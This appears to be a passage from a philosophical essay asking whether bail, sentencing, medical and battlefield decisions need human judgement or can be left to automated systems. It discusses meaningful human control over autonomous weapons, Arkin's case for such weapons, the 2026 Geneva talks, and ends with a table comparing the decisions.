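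Soldiers must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no correct formula for weighing the destruction of a bridge against harm to the people who live near it. Asaro thinks the law therefore requires deliberation about civilians' lives instead of prescribing a calculation. He draws the same conclusion about courts, under the heading "Justice cannot be automated", and suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated detention, eviction and denial of healthcare.

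He thinks the person approving an attack also needs time, training, information and accountability, because somebody who presses a button to approve each target on a fast-moving list may be "no better than an automaton". Journalists have raised this worry about Lavender, a system that helped the Israeli army identify suspected militants in Gaza. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target, while the army said its analysts examined targets independently. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) rightly cautions that such systems support the choice of targets and aren't autonomous weapons, though if the 20-second figure is accurate, that distinction made little difference to the people on the list.

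### What meaningful human control requires

Many governments and campaigners say that weapons must remain under meaningful human control, and Taylor adapted this demand for sentencing. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to specify what such control requires. They extend Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements, responsiveness to reasons and ownership, to mechanisms that include machines.

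Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a truck only if no children are near it. Her weapon tracks this reason if, in a wide range of circumstances, it would attack when no children are near and hold its fire when there are. It does not track the reason if it held its fire near children only because of fog.

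The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justly blame her for its effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the army's business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition and there is a responsibility gap.

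Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon can be under human control with nobody watching it. Asaro requires a human decision shortly before each attack, but they allow control to be exercised earlier and from further away, for example by a commander who carefully limits where and when the weapon operates. They doubt that commanders can do this well at present, because it requires a sound grasp of the weapon's accuracy, its software and the battlefield. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a commander who uses a weapon she knows can't avoid harming civilians can be fully in control while committing a war crime.

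The account also applies in the courtroom. A chief judge who understood her county's tool, limited its use and expected to answer for it could meet the tracing condition without reading each file. The tool used to jail the man after the flood did not track a reason for missing court that any judge would have accepted.

### A weapon that spares civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has argued that autonomous weapons might obey the law of war better than soldiers do. An army can risk losing a robot in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot first, and the robot could contain an "ethical governor", a program that blocks any attack the law forbids. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers wrongly kill 90 civilians in 1,000 strikes and that such a weapon would wrongly kill 60. The families of 30 people could then ask why the army hadn't used the weapon.

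Asaro replies that an army could give the machine's advice to a soldier and leave the decision to her. It could also let her operate the weapon remotely, out of danger, which would remove much of the fear that causes mistakes. This is a good reply if she corrects the machine's mistakes more often than she overrides good advice. If she doesn't, and 75 civilians die instead of 60, his principle still requires her to decide. He would have to say that having a person consider every killing justifies the 15 extra deaths, even though those 15 people gained nothing from her consideration.

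He has a better answer, which is that the army might carry out more strikes, because weapons that keep its own soldiers safe also make fighting politically easier. If having the safer weapon led the army to carry out 2,000 strikes instead of 1,000, 120 civilians would die, even though the weapon made fewer mistakes per strike. Armies may also disagree about who counts as a civilian, so it is unclear who would check the figure of 60.

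Asaro's opponents include Anderson and Waxman. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), they reject a categorical ban and prefer to assess each weapon under existing law. The legal scholar Schmitt also disputes the case for a ban, and he opens his reply to Human Rights Watch with an old saying that a sword is only "a tool in the killer's hands".

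In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow concedes that the case for letting machines choose targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics admit, but he still thinks that using such weapons fails to respect the enemy's humanity. His argument is strongest if the robot does the killing, because then nobody has related to the victim as a person. If the robot is only a means that soldiers use, the disrespect depends on conventions about which ways of killing are degrading. Sparrow thinks disrespect of this kind is enough to justify a prohibition. However, soldiers who fire a shell at a distant map reference also take little notice of the people they kill, so his argument may condemn more of modern war than he intends.

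### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements for a future instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged governments to start negotiating a treaty at the review conference that November.

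Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons, but the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. The month before the conference, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement.

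The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the others. The objection to unpredictable weapons is that nobody can properly control them, and better engineering might answer it. The ban on targeting people would apply however accurate the weapon became, which is closer to Asaro's position. An autonomous system that shoots down missiles could fall outside both bans.

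### Five decisions compared

The table applies the four questions to these decisions and to bail and sentencing. It divides medicine into diagnosis and treatment because their answers differ.

| Decision | Serves or burdens the person | Consent | A fact to be right about | A judgement on the person | Demand for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Serves | Usually | Yes | No | Weak if the patient prefers the machine |
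| Treatment | Serves | Usually | Partly, since the patient's values matter too | No | Moderate: someone should answer for the advice |
| Investigating a family | May serve the child, burdens the parents | No | Partly: whether the child is in danger | Suspicion | Moderate to strong: someone should check the records |
| Bail | Burdens | No | Partly: whether he would reoffend or miss court | Suspicion, not condemnation | Moderate to strong: someone should answer for the threshold and hear objections |
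| Sentencing | Burdens | No | Guilt, but not the right sentence | Condemnation | Strong: someone with public standing should grade the crime |
| Killing in war | Destroys | No | Partly: whether he is a combatant, but not what civilian losses are acceptable | Disputed | Strongest: nobody can correct a mistake |

Consent is the largest difference between medicine and the courts. A patient who would rather trust a machine can give up her claim to a doctor's judgement, just as she can refuse treatment. A defendant might also give up his claim to a person's judgement if a court offered him the choice, but nobody else can give it up for him.

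When people can later check a prediction against the facts, they can find out whether the machine predicts better than a person, so there is less reason to demand a human predictor. Someone still has to choose the threshold for acting on the prediction. No fact settles how long a prison sentence should be or how many civilian deaths an army may risk, so accuracy can't be a reason to let a machine decide these questions, and people reasonably ask whose judgement they are living under.

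Because a criminal sentence condemns the offender, there is a stronger case for requiring a person to answer for it, though perhaps not for requiring a judge to consider each burglar afresh. The reason to have a call worker look at each family is more practical: in Allegheny County, workers noticed when the screening tool was wrong. A county whose workers never noticed such errors would have much less reason to keep them in that role.

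The severity of the harm supports both sides. The more a person stands to lose, the more reason he has to want someone to consider his case, but also the more reason to want the decision made by whoever or whatever makes fewer mistakes.
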